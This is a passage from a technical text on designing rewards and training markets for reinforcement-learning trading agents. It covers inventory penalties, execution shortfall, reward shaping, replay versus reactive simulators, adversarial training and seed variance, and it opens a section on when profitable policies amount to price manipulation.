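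### Penalties on inventory

The textbook charge is quadratic:

r = Ψ − φQ²

If price changes are unpredictable with variance σ² per step, the profit on an inventory of Q has variance σ²Q². A quadratic penalty φQ² with φ = λσ² therefore subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of variance, which applies Almgren and Chriss's trade-off between cost and risk at each step. The penalty for holding 1,000 shares is 100 times the penalty for holding 100, so the agent will hold small inventories but quickly reduces large ones.

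The agent may sell its shares too quickly, paying the spread when a buyer would have taken them a minute later, or it may quote so far from the mid-price that it hardly trades. A fixed φ also assumes constant volatility. If price moves become three times as large, their variance becomes nine times as large, but the penalty stays the same.

Cheridito and Weiss measured what a penalty costs. Theirs is linear, 0.01 for each lot held at the end of each step. They trained their agent with and without it, for a maximum of M = 2 or M = 20 lots on offer at a time. These are average cash flows per lot and their standard deviations:

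| Other traders | M | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 7.95 ± 8.20 | 6.03 ± 2.81 |
| Random | 20 | 5.35 ± 2.39 | 4.66 ± 1.41 |
| Random and current imbalance | 2 | 9.55 ± 3.05 | 9.11 ± 2.20 |
| Random and current imbalance | 20 | 5.72 ± 1.28 | 5.68 ± 1.03 |
| The same and past imbalance | 2 | 9.05 ± 3.55 | 8.55 ± 2.40 |
| The same and past imbalance | 20 | 5.16 ± 1.35 | 4.99 ± 1.07 |

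The penalty lowered both profit and risk in every case. Cheridito and Weiss seem too harsh when they conclude from the smaller reductions in the last four rows that a fixed penalty isn't effective when order flow depends on the state of the book. In those rows, the penalty cut the standard deviation by between a fifth and a third and profit by at most 6%, whereas in the random market with M = 2 it cut the standard deviation by two thirds and profit by 24%.

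In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) argues that no fixed inventory penalty can be optimal, because a market maker with plenty of cash can afford more inventory than one with little. The proposed penalty grows with inventory up to a threshold equal to the agent's cash divided by the recent share price, multiplied by a constant. With $10,000 in cash, a share price of $10 and a constant of one, the threshold is 1,000 shares. Above the threshold, the penalty is a set multiple of the size of that step's reward. If the multiple is one, the penalty cancels any gain and doubles any loss.

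Such an agent may take bigger risks after a lucky run, since its winnings raise the threshold. It also can't observe the threshold that determines its penalty, because its eight inputs include inventory, spread and recent trades but not its cash. Fernández Vicente later kept profit and inventory as separate objectives instead of adding them up, and found that this worked better.

An agent can also fail by doing nothing. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) compares two market-making agents rewarded for realised profit, meaning profit on closed positions. The agent trained without a penalty for high inventory and low cash repeatedly earned exactly zero, and the paper suggests it may have learned that most trades lose money. The penalised agent consistently earned more. Rewarding realised profit also gives an agent a reason to keep losing positions open, because a loss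 doesn't reduce its reward until it closes the position.

### Unfinished orders and the shortfall in each step

Designers commonly push an execution agent to finish its order by adding a terminal penalty of c for each share left when time runs out. Suppose c is five cents and the reward for selling a share is its sale price minus the starting price. Once the price has dropped by more than five cents, selling a share lowers the total reward more than leaving it unsold, so the agent stops selling in a falling market, when its client may most want to sell. A much larger c prevents this, but the agent may then sell too fast early on to avoid any risk of the penalty.

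The alternative is to force the agent to sell whatever is left and count the actual cost of that sale. *TT-DAC-PS* (Zaznov, Badii and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent that sells a million shares in 1,000 steps. The agent can sell at most 10,000 shares per step, except in the last step, when it must sell everything left. This removes the need for c, but the simulator must then realistically price what could be a very large order.

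Valuing leftover shares at the mid-price overstates their worth. When Cheridito and Weiss let their market maker keep up to half of M lots at the end, valued at the mid-price, its average result rose by 0.3 to 0.6 per lot in every market. At least part of that gain comes from the valuation method, because selling those lots would have cost the spread.

Before the deadline, the natural reward is the implementation shortfall of each slice:

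rₖ = nₖ(Pₖ − S₀)

with the symbols of the first section's price model. In that section's two-slice sale of 1,000 shares, the rewards are −50 and −75. They add up to the right total, but the timing is misleading. The first sale lowered the mid-price by five cents, which cost 25 dollars on the remaining 500 shares, and that cost appears only in the second reward. An agent that discounts later rewards will give too little weight to its permanent impact.

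Zaznov and colleagues use a different reward for each step:

rₜ = [U(qₜ₋₁) − U(qₜ)] / U(qₜ₋₁)

Here q is the number of shares left and U is the expected cost of selling them plus a penalty for risk. The agent gets feedback at every step, but the rewards don't add up to the shortfall. If U is simply proportional to q, selling everything at once earns a total reward of 1, selling half and then the rest earns 1.5, and halving the holding ten times before selling the remainder earns 6, whatever prices the agent gets.

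The trained agent still had the lowest or joint-lowest average actual shortfall on eight of ten US stocks. But on most of them its confidence interval overlapped with that of the Almgren–Chriss schedule, and two other learning algorithms in the same environment did about as badly as the even schedule. The experiments varied the algorithm but not the reward, so they can't show whether the reward helped.

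### Risk-adjusted objectives

A designer can also put risk into the objective directly, for example by maximising

E[W] − λ Var[W]

where W is the profit over the whole episode. Bai and colleagues describe two market-making studies with variance penalties: a 2021 one whose agent beat a conventional method in simulation, and a 2019 one that handled up to 100 bonds at once.

Penalizing the variance of profits makes them steadier, but it also counts an unusually large gain as risk. The variance is estimated from the training episodes, so it can miss rare losses. For example, a policy that earns a dollar on each of 999 days and loses 2,000 dollars on the thousandth loses money on average, but it appears to have no risk if the training data leaves out the thousandth day.

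An exponential utility, −e^(−bx) for a profit of x, weighs losses more than gains of the same size, and b sets how much more. Zimmer and Costa apply it to each step's profit and add up the results, which differs from applying it to the final profit. With b = 0.1, gaining ten dollars and then losing them gives −0.37 − 2.72 = −3.09, while two steps with no profit give −2. The final profit is zero either way, so the agent would give up some money to avoid fluctuations that cancel out.

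### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

All the penalties above change which policy is best, usually on purpose. Sometimes a designer only wants the agent to learn faster. Potential-based reward shaping does this by choosing a function Φ of the state, the potential, and adding to each reward

γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted additions are

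[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel, so if Φ is zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the final potential must be zero because otherwise some policies would get a higher total reward just for finishing in certain states.

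Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to additions that lacked this form. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best.

In the execution example, let Φ be the number of shares left times the difference between the current mid-price and the starting price. Φ is zero at the start, because the two prices are equal, and at the end, because no shares are left. With γ = 1, the rewards change from −50 and −75 to −75 and −50. The total is still −125, but each step's reward now includes the cost of the permanent impact the agent causes in that step.

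Cheridito and Weiss's potential is inventory times the mid-price. Suppose their market maker buys ten lots at 1,000 while the mid-price is 1,000.5, and later sells them at 1,001 with the mid-price unchanged. If the reward counts only cash, it is −10,000 for the first trade and 10,010 for the second. With the change in inventory value added, both rewards are 5, so the agent gets a positive reward for each good trade immediately. Inventory may remain at the end of an episode, so the terminal reward subtracts its value at the mid-price and adds the proceeds of a final market order.

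This is the agent that beat the simple quoting rules in the previous section, and its lead per lot was even larger with M = 2. Cheridito and Weiss say that shaping speeds up learning, which is plausible given the example above. But their comparisons vary the inventory penalty, the final inventory limit and how the agent draws its actions, but not the shaping, so we don't know how much shaping helps.

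The theorem also covers only the best policy, not what an agent does while it is still learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) includes a navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. Halfway there, a step into the lava brings a shaping reward of 0.5, and a step toward the goal brings at most 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total in both cases, but an agent that has just started learning encounters the larger immediate reward first. The classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so it doesn't automatically extend to a potential that the designer keeps adjusting during training.

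Shaping can't replace an inventory penalty. Suppose an agent's inventory Q goes from 0 to 10 lots, stays there for a step and returns to 0. With φ = 1, the quadratic penalty subtracts 100 from the reward twice, or 200 in total. If the designer uses −Q² as a potential instead, the agent loses 100 when it buys, nothing while it holds and gets 100 back when it sells. The total is zero, so the best policy carries as much inventory as before, and the designer has to change the objective to make it more cautious.

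### What profit leaves out

None of these rewards includes what the agent's trades cost other people. In the first section's example of two sellers, an agent that switches from selling 500 shares first to selling 600 first saves two dollars, while the other seller, who keeps an even schedule, loses five. The buyers gain the remaining three. The agent's reward contains only its own two dollars. Costs like these are partly transfers between traders, but the reward also omits any effect the agent's trading has in making prices more erratic or driving others out of the market.

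The reward also leaves out the law, as the first section noted for spoofing. Designers can sometimes add these missing considerations as penalties. According to Bai and colleagues, the first study of reinforcement learning for market making, in 2001, already rewarded its agent for market quality, such as a narrow spread. A spread is easy to measure, but an agent could earn that reward by offering a single share at a better price, which helps almost nobody.

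To enforce a legal limit through the reward, the program that computes the reward has to detect violations. Suppose a forbidden tactic earns 50 dollars and the program catches it 20% of the time. The penalty must exceed 250 dollars to make the tactic unprofitable on average. If the program also wrongly flags 2% of lawful orders, a 250-dollar penalty costs the agent an average of five dollars per lawful order, and it will stop placing orders that earn only two dollars. Training also favours whichever version of the tactic the program catches least often, so the program has to be accurate on variants that nobody has tried yet as well as on past violations.

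Some violations depend on why a trader placed an order, which the order records don't show. Spoofing involves cancelling orders, for example, but Cheridito and Weiss's agent cancelled between 25% and 56% of its limit-order volume, largely because it was moving its quotes as the market changed. Penalizing every cancellation would make the agent a worse market maker without distinguishing legitimate cancellations from spoofing.

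To penalise harm to other traders, the designer needs to compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent. In historical replay, the recorded prices are the same whatever the agent does, so the agent's measured effect on them is always zero. With a reactive simulator, the designer can run the same episode with and without the agent and compare the results, but the penalty is only as accurate as the simulated traders' responses. The designer must also decide how many dollars of profit a given amount of harm is worth.

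Rules about a single order are easier to enforce and don't need a penalty. Zaznov and colleagues build a limit of 10,000 shares per step into the program that converts the agent's output into an order, so the agent can't exceed it until the forced sale at the end, however profitable that would be. A firm can limit inventory or a quote's distance from the mid-price in the same way. It can't do this for a rule about an order's purpose, or about its effect on what other traders believe, unless it can turn that rule into something a program can check before the order goes out.

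## The training market: replay, simulation and conditions never met

Trading agents usually learn in a simulated market. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) identifies the most common kind as historical replay, in which a program feeds the agent recorded market data as if it were live. The recording shows what other traders did on a day when the agent placed no orders. It can't show how they would have reacted to the agent's orders, and the agent needs those reactions to learn what its orders cost. Recording more days doesn't solve this counterfactual problem, and neither would an experiment on a real exchange, since nobody can run the same day twice, once with an order and once without it.

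### A profit that exists only in replay

Suppose an agent has found a pattern in the order book that correctly predicts a price rise. When the pattern appears, the best ask is $10.02, and a minute later the best bid is $10.04. The agent buys the 200 shares on offer at $10.02. In the recording, sellers offer another 200 shares at that price a second later, so the agent buys those too, and it repeats this until it holds 1,000 shares. A minute later it sells them all at $10.04, again in lots of 200.

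In a live market, sellers would notice the repeated purchases. Suppose they raise their price by a cent after each one, buyers lower theirs by a cent after each of the agent's sales, and the effect of the purchases fades before the agent starts selling.

| Shares | Average purchase price, live | Average sale price, live | Profit in replay (dollars) | Profit live (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.02 | 10.04 | 4 | 4 |
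| 400 | 10.025 | 10.035 | 8 | 4 |
| 600 | 10.03 | 10.03 | 12 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10.04 | 10.02 | 20 | −20 |

The forecast is good enough that a trader who buys 200 shares makes money from it. But profit in replay keeps growing with trade size, so an agent trained there learns to trade 1,000 shares, the size that loses the most in a live market. This problem is worse for a learned strategy than for a hand-written one, because the agent searches for the actions with the highest simulated profit, and these tend to include the ones whose cost the simulation underestimates most.

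The replay in this example is fairly careful, because it accounts for the agent's direct impact by removing from the book the shares that the agent buys. Replay leaves out indirect impact, which is the change in what other traders do next. Nagy, Calliess and Zohren (2023), in *Asynchronous Deep Double Duelling Q-Learning for Trading-Signal Execution*, name this as a limitation of their training market, which inserts the agent's orders into recorded Nasdaq messages. The omission probably matters less for their agent than for most, since each of its orders is for a single share.

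How long impact lasts matters as much as its size. If the five-cent rise caused by the purchases never faded, the agent would sell its 1,000 shares at an average of 10.07 and make 30 dollars, more than in replay. An agent trained in a simulator with impact of the right size but no decay would therefore learn to make the same trade.

Balch and colleagues compared replayed and simulated markets. In a replay of one morning's orders, they sent market orders to buy twice the number of shares available at the best ask. The mid-price jumped and then drifted back toward its recorded path, because the recorded orders kept arriving at the recorded prices. After orders for half the shares at the best ask, the price fell slightly, though this fall is probably an artefact.

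They then sent large orders into a simulated market of 100 simple traders, running each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the order and once without. This time the price settled at a new level. The simulated traders now held different quantities of the share, which changed what they would pay for more, and some also adjusted to the new quotes. Balch and colleagues did not claim to know which market was more realistic, although the lasting effect agrees better with existing models of price impact.

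### Four kinds of training market

| Training market | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Real order flow, including patterns nobody has modelled | Nobody reacts to the agent |
| Replay with an impact formula | Large orders cost more per share than small ones | The designer fixes the size and decay of impact in advance |
| Agent-based simulator | Other traders respond, and the designer can create new conditions | The simulated traders may behave unlike real ones |
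| Generative model of order flow | It learns order flow from data and can respond to the agent | The response can be wrong even when the order flow looks real |

ABIDES, the simulator that Balch and colleagues used, is the best-known agent-based market. Its traders follow simple rules, such as buying after a price rise or trading toward an estimate of the share's true value. In *JAX-LOB*, Frey, Sapora and colleagues (2023) describe an execution agent that trained in ABIDES with such traders added to historical orders and ended up following the even schedule. They consider these traders' rules too simplistic and see the difficulty of writing realistic ones as the main weakness of agent-based markets.

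JAX-LOB is a matching engine, the part of an exchange that pairs buy and sell orders, and it runs thousands of order books at once on a graphics processor. It often appears alongside ABIDES, but it contains no traders. It made training at least seven times faster, with 550 steps a second against 74. Speed helps when the data are noisy, but it doesn't make the market react. When JAX-LOB processes historical orders, it is a fast replay with direct impact only. It becomes a reactive simulator if the orders come from simulated traders or a generative model.

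Generative models range from tables of probabilities to large neural networks. In a queue-reactive model, the chance that the next event is a new order, a cancellation or a trade depends on the current state of the order book. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, point out that in such a model a large purchase shrinks the queues and raises the price while the agent is buying, but afterwards the model generates events as if the purchase had never happened. They argue that a simulator that leaves out the user's own effect on the market overstates profit and understates risk.

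To remedy this, they add a memory to the model, a running total of purchases minus sales in which older trades count less. After a run of purchases, this memory makes sales more likely. The price then rises more and more slowly during a large purchase and partly falls back afterwards, as in real markets. With this change, the profits of their test strategies became highly sensitive to the details of execution. They designed the model for shares whose spread is nearly always one tick, and tested it on four US stocks priced at around 30 dollars.

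### What changes when impact has a price

Many training environments charge a flat fee, often ten basis points of the value traded, whatever the size of the order. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, compared this fee with a cost formula based on Almgren and Chriss's model. Per dollar traded, their formula charges

ε + (α/2 + β) σ x/V

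where ε is half the spread (five basis points by default), σ is daily volatility, x is the size of the trade and V is the average daily volume. The constants α and β set the permanent and temporary impact. If α/2 + β = 1 and volatility is 2%, a trade of 1% of daily volume costs seven basis points and a trade of 10% costs 25.

The researchers used five standard learning algorithms to train agents to trade NASDAQ 100 stocks. They trained the agents on daily data from 2010 onward and tested them on 2025. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the return above a risk-free rate, divided by volatility. PPO and TD3 are two of the five algorithms, and both are actor-critic methods.

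| Stock-trading agent | Return, flat fee | Return, impact formula | Sharpe ratio, flat fee | Sharpe ratio, impact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, tuned settings | 34% | 25% | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| TD3, tuned settings | 24% | 30% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| TD3, default settings | 22% | 18% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

An equally weighted fund of the same index returned 19%. TD3 with default settings showed the clearest change in behaviour. It replaced 19% of its portfolio each day under the flat fee, at a daily cost of 200,000 dollars, but only 1% under the impact formula, at a daily cost of 8,000 dollars. A flat fee gives an agent little reason to keep its orders small, because the rate is the same for any size.

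The returns are harder to interpret, partly because the impact formula charges less than the flat fee for small trades. PPO's trading costs fell by 55% although its daily turnover fell only from 1.3% to 1.1%, so most of the saving must have come from a lower charge per dollar traded. Abbade and Costa also tested each agent under the cost model it had trained with. To find out whether training with impact produces a better policy, they would have needed to test the flat-fee agents with impact costs too. They give a single result for each configuration, with no margin of error, so the changes in which algorithm came first could be due to chance.

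In their version of an environment that allows borrowing and short selling, one algorithm's Sharpe ratio rose from −2.1 to 0.3 with the formula, while another's fell from −0.5 to −1.2. Either the cost model strongly affects results there, or results vary widely from one training run to the next. The second explanation seems plausible given the cryptocurrency study below.

### Do generative models react like real markets?

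The literature uses the word metaorder for a large order that a firm executes in slices. Studies of real metaorders in shares, futures and currencies find that the price moves by about

I = σ Y (Q/V)^β, with β ≈ 0.5 and Y ≈ 0.5

where Q is the size of the metaorder. With daily volatility of 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1, or ten basis points. Buying four times as much only doubles the impact, because β is a half. After the buying stops, the impact falls to about two thirds of its peak fairly quickly, and eventually to about half.

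Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested whether five neural networks trained to predict the next order-book message reproduce this pattern for five Nasdaq stocks. They gave each model a stretch of real data, then let it generate new messages while they inserted 100 small market orders, about 10% of all market orders in that period. They did this with buy orders and with sell orders and took half the difference between the two results, which cancels any drift the model has on its own.

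They also repeated each run without giving the model any information about the inserted orders. The simulated exchange still filled those orders, so any impact in the repeat run is mechanical, caused by the shares the orders removed. Any additional impact in the original run comes from the model's reaction. To measure how the impact decays, they inserted ten orders, stopped, and tracked the price for ten times as long as the trading had taken.

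These are the results for AMD, with three of their simpler simulators for comparison:

| Market | Exponent β | Size Y | Impact left at the end, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real markets | 0.5 | 0.5 | About half to two thirds |
| Plain replay | No impact found | No impact found | No impact found |
| Replay with decaying impact | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Queue-reactive model | 0.72 | 0.09 | 1.12 |
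| Best neural model by exponent | 0.66 | 2.24 | 1.19 |
| Other four neural models | 0.79 to 0.93 | 4.00 to 8.57 | 0.88 to 1.36 |

All five neural models reacted to the orders on all five stocks, with visible impact at least three times the blind impact in every case. The models had therefore learned some response to large orders without being trained to produce one, but the response was much too large. On the one stock missing from their training data, Y was between 12 and 50.

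The exponents and the lack of decay are weaker evidence against the neural models, because replay with decaying impact also missed the benchmark's pass marks on both measures. It was meant as a positive control, with realistic impact written into the market. Nigmatulin and colleagues explain that with orders spaced this far apart, most of the decay happens between orders, so little is left to see at the end. The better evidence is that the neural models' impact was two to nine times as large as the control's, and that in four of the five the price kept moving in the direction of the trades after they had stopped. In the fifth, the price did fall back, but it also drifted heavily when nobody was trading.

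Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute the failure to short memory. The models trained on sequences of 500 or 4,000 messages, while a metaorder in AMD takes about 40,000, so by the end the price from before the buying began is no longer in a model's memory. The 4,000-message models did no better than the 500-message ones, but 4,000 messages is still only about a tenth of a metaorder.

An execution agent trained in such a market would trade too cautiously because price impact is too expensive, and it would have no reason to pause between slices because the price never recovers. The usual checks would miss this, since they compare generated spreads, volumes and waiting times with real ones. On some stocks, the models that did best on these comparisons had the least realistic impact.

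### An execution agent in a reactive market

Olby, Bacalum and colleagues (2025), in *Right Place, Right Time*, trained an agent to sell 5,000 units of Hang Seng index futures over a day in an agent-based simulator made by their employer, Simudyne. Like Balch and colleagues, they ran each simulation with and without the agent's orders, using the same random numbers. This let them divide slippage (the implementation shortfall per unit) into the part the agent caused and the part that would have happened anyway.

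The agent observes nothing about the market and only chooses the times of day around which to concentrate its 1,000 small orders. It was trained on a simulation of 11 September 2023 and tested on a simulation of the following day. The table, in which lower values are better, shows averages over ten runs for the version with two unrestricted trading periods, along with the even schedule and one that trades in proportion to market volume.

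| Schedule | Price movement without the agent | Agent's own impact | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | −8.47 | 42.57 | 34.09 |
| In proportion to volume | −5.33 | 40.90 | 35.58 |
| Learned, rewarded for low slippage | −28.75 | 48.54 | 19.79 |
| Learned, rewarded for low impact | −2.67 | 30.89 | 28.22 |

The agent rewarded for low slippage has the best total, but it had more impact than the even schedule. Its whole advantage came from happening to sell when the price was favourable. Because the agent can't observe the market, it would repeat that advantage only if prices moved at similar times on other days, and one test day is no evidence that they do. Someone who saw only the last column would probably conclude that the agent had learned to reduce its impact.

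The result for the agent rewarded for low impact is more encouraging. It reduced impact by 27%, mostly by trading in the busy period after lunch, when an order should disturb the market less. That strategy makes economic sense and could carry over to other days. How close the 27% is to the reduction in a real market depends on the simulator's impact function, which Simudyne fitted to how prices had responded, second by second, to an excess of purchases or sales.

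### Conditions absent from training

Even if the training market reacted perfectly to the agent's orders, the policy could still face distribution shift, where it trades in conditions that differ from those it trained in. A neural network will output an order even for an input unlike anything in its training data, but training gives no assurance that the order is sensible. Sometimes the inputs look familiar but what follows them has changed, for example because other firms have adopted a new strategy. This is harder to notice because no input is out of range.

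Rare events are the most obvious conditions an agent may never meet in training. If a crash happens on one trading day in 500 on average, a 250-day training record has a 61% chance of containing no crashes.

Designers can add unusual conditions to the training data. *DiffLOB* (2026) describes a model that generates order books to match a future trend, volatility, liquidity and balance of orders chosen by the user. Adding such samples to real data improved forecasts of extreme market conditions. The model simulates what the market would look like if it became volatile. An agent also needs the counterfactual from the start of this section, how the market would react to an order, which the model does not simulate.

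### An adversary that chooses the market

Adversarial training leaves the choice of conditions to a second learning agent. In Yang and Xu's market-making study, which the section on state used to compare kinds of memory, the adversary doesn't trade. At the start of each episode it chooses six settings of the simulated market, within fixed limits:

- the drift of the price, from −5 to 5
- the usual rate of incoming orders
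- how quickly the chance of a trade falls as a quote moves away from the mid-price
- how strongly each trade sets off further trades
- how quickly that effect fades
- how far each of the market maker's trades moves the price

The adversary's reward is the negative of the market maker's, so it learns to find the conditions in which the market maker's current policy does worst. The market maker then improves in those conditions, and the adversary searches for new weaknesses.

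Yang and Xu compared four agents. One trained only in a standard market, with no drift, clustering or impact. Another trained in randomly drawn conditions. A third faced an adversary with only the first three settings, following an earlier method by Spooner and Savani, and the fourth faced the full adversary and also had the recurrent network. The table gives average final wealth, with the average of the worst 10% of outcomes in brackets:

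| Training | Standard market | Rising price | Falling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard market only | 15.0 (3.9) | 9.8 (−1.6) | 20.1 (9.0) |
| Random conditions | 20.9 (9.4) | 15.3 (2.6) | 27.3 (15.2) |
| Adversary with three settings | 19.8 (8.2) | 17.6 (5.7) | 22.2 (10.7) |
| Adversary with six settings, recurrent network | 27.0 (14.6) | 27.0 (15.2) | 27.9 (14.2) |

The agent in the last row performed no worse in normal conditions, although robustness would be expected to reduce performance there. This can't settle whether robustness has that drawback, because the agent also had a better network. The agent in the first row trained only in the standard market and should have been hard to beat there, but it came last, probably because it hadn't finished learning.

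Comparing random conditions with the three-setting adversary is more informative, since neither agent had the recurrent network. The adversary's agent earned 6% less in the standard market and 19% less when the price fell, but 15% more when it rose. The likely reason is that the agent trained on random conditions tended to finish owing about 1.5 units of the asset, which pays when prices fall. An adversary can punish that habit by making prices rise, and the agent trained against it finished owing only about 0.5. Over all 19 test markets, though, its worst outcomes were better than the other agent's in only nine. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, as the random conditions also included clustering and impact.)

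All 19 test markets lie within the limits the adversary could choose from. The volatility of the random price movements was the same in all of them, and conditions stayed fixed within each episode. The results are therefore evidence of robustness to difficult combinations of familiar conditions, but not to sudden price jumps or markets that change halfway through the day, because neither the adversary nor the tests included these.

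### A hundred training runs of the same agent

Randomness in training is another source of risk. A learning algorithm uses random numbers to set up its network and explore, so the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, can determine what kind of policy the agent learns. Most studies use few seeds. Yang and Xu, for example, used five, while Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, trained each of their agents 100 times.

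The task was to sell 20 units of Bitcoin within 50 minutes, with a decision every five minutes, in a replay of order books from the exchange Binance. The agents trained on six days in January 2023 and took the same 500 test episodes from five later days. One was a double deep Q-network. Another divided the episodes among eight such networks, called experts. Costs are implementation shortfalls in basis points:

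| Policy | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 5% of episodes | Runs that never traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything at once | 0.21 | 0.8 | – |
| Even schedule | 0.39 | 74.0 | – |
| Single network | 1.08 | 110.8 | 11 of 100 |
| Eight experts | 1.05 | 122.2 | 0 of 100 |
| Single network, as large as all eight | 0.95 | 104.1 | 4 of 100 |

Every learned policy did worse than the even schedule, both on average and in the worst cases. On a million-dollar order, the single network's cost averaged 108 dollars, but in the worst 5% of episodes it was about 11,000 dollars. Dividing the work among experts made results more consistent across training runs, at least in this sample, but it also made each policy's worst episodes worse. A firm that looked only at the consistency between runs might think it had reduced its risk.

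In 11 of the 100 runs, the single network learned to do nothing. It waited in all 500 episodes until time ran out and the program sold everything for it. The reward helps explain this because it compared each sale with the current mid-price instead of the starting price, so waiting carried no penalty until the end. The agent was also still choosing 88% of its actions at random when training finished, which left it little chance to learn from its own decisions. The experts never failed so completely, but Ardaiz and colleagues estimate that they did nothing in about a quarter of episodes, which a count of completely failed runs misses.

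Two changes that each seemed to work alone failed when combined. In a second set of runs, reducing random actions over the course of training lowered the number of single networks that never traded from 12 in 100 to none. When only the reward was corrected, all 30 runs traded. With both changes, 19 of 30 runs never traded, a problem that a developer testing each change separately would have missed. The benefit of reducing random actions was statistically significant after 100 runs, but not after 30.

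With fewer random actions, the eight experts achieved an average cost of 0.01 basis points, which means selling at almost exactly the starting price. Ardaiz and colleagues decline to call this good execution. In their replay, the market does not react to the agent, and orders larger than the visible book cost very little. The 20 units roughly equal all the visible buy orders combined, yet selling them at once cost only 0.21 basis points. A learning algorithm that worked perfectly in this replay would have learned to sell this way, although it would be one of the worst ways to sell in a live market.

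### What a good test score supports

Both the mean and the median can hide how a trading policy usually performs. In *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams*, Byrd (2025) trained a trading agent on an earlier part of a day and tested it on the last part. Over 480 experiments, the median profit was 357 dollars and the mean was 42 cents. Byrd attributes the difference to a few especially bad periods. But at least a quarter of the experiments lost about 397 dollars or more, so the policy looks more like a bet with roughly even odds than a good policy with occasional large losses.

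The number of test episodes can also be misleading. Ardaiz and colleagues' 500 episodes all come from the same five days, and many of them overlap. The even schedule cost 0.39 basis points over all 500 episodes but gained 1.66 basis points over the first 120. Training 100 agents is a very good way to measure how much results vary by chance between training runs, but it can't show how the next month's market will differ from those five days.

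If the chance of a rare disaster on any day is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent days is (1 − p)ⁿ. p could be as high as 0.6%, and 500 days would still pass without a disaster about one time in twenty. That rate would mean more than one disaster a year. Simulated days can count toward n only if the simulator produces disasters as often as the real market does, and nobody knows how often that is.

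A good score in replay is decent evidence for a policy if its orders are small relative to other trading and the market resembles the recorded one. For larger orders, the score depends on the impact model, and a test in a different simulator from the one used in training would be more convincing. A policy that does well only in its own training market has probably learned that market's errors. For a policy that trades aggressively, a poor replay score is more informative than a good one, because including the policy's market impact would usually make the result worse.

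Trading small amounts on a real exchange gives the firm evidence of how the market reacts to its orders, but not of how the market would have moved without them. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) offers a way to estimate this. Its method takes the queue of orders as it developed during a trade and repeatedly simulates how the queue might have developed without that trade, which gives a range of estimates for the trade's impact. The estimates depend on a model of how orders arrive, and they apply only to the size that the firm traded. If impact grows as a power of order size, an order 100 times as large would have 10 times the impact with an exponent of 0.5, and 63 times with an exponent of 0.9.

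## Manipulation: when a profitable policy is an abusive one

In historical replay, an agent cannot profit by misleading other traders, because the recorded traders never react to it. A reactive simulator makes this possible because its traders respond to the agent's orders. From those responses the agent can learn what its orders cost, but also that moving the price is sometimes profitable.

### Price impact, dynamic arbitrage and the law

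Price impact alone is not abuse. The 400-share purchase in the first section raised the mid-price by half a cent, which was only a cost to the buyer.

Dynamic arbitrage is a property of a market model. Huberman and Stanzl defined it in 2004, and Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, use their definition. Let vₜ be the quantity traded in step t, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, and let X be the trader's cash after T steps. The model contains a dynamic arbitrage if some sequence of trades has

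v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T = 0 and E[X] > 0.

Suppose a trader starts and ends with no holdings. If the price has no trend of its own, any expected profit must come from the trader's price impact. Mathematicians often call such a profitable strategy "price manipulation", although the definition doesn't require deception or intent.

Legal definitions of manipulation usually refer to intent. The US Commodity Exchange Act, as amended by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, describes spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques* (2024) cites Pirrong's broader definition of price manipulation as "intentional conduct that causes market prices to diverge from their competitive level". *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) reports that the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading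 Commission (CFTC), filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a $920 million settlement.

Selling a large holding in a hurry pushes the price down, but it involves no arbitrage and is not an offence. Spoofing to get a better price for shares one already owns is an offence, even though it involves no round trip. A manipulator may plan a profitable round trip, and a learning algorithm may find exactly the same trades by chance.

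### Why a round trip can pay

Tsaknaki and colleagues change one thing in Almgren and Chriss's price model, the shape of permanent impact:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + f(vₜ) + noise, with f(v) = θ |v|^δ for a purchase and −θ |v|^δ for a sale

Price paid or received = Sₜ₋₁ + a vₜ

Here θ sets the size of permanent impact, and a sets the size of temporary impact. If δ = 1, permanent impact is linear, as in the first section. If δ is less than 1, it is concave, so a trade twice as large moves the price less than twice as far.

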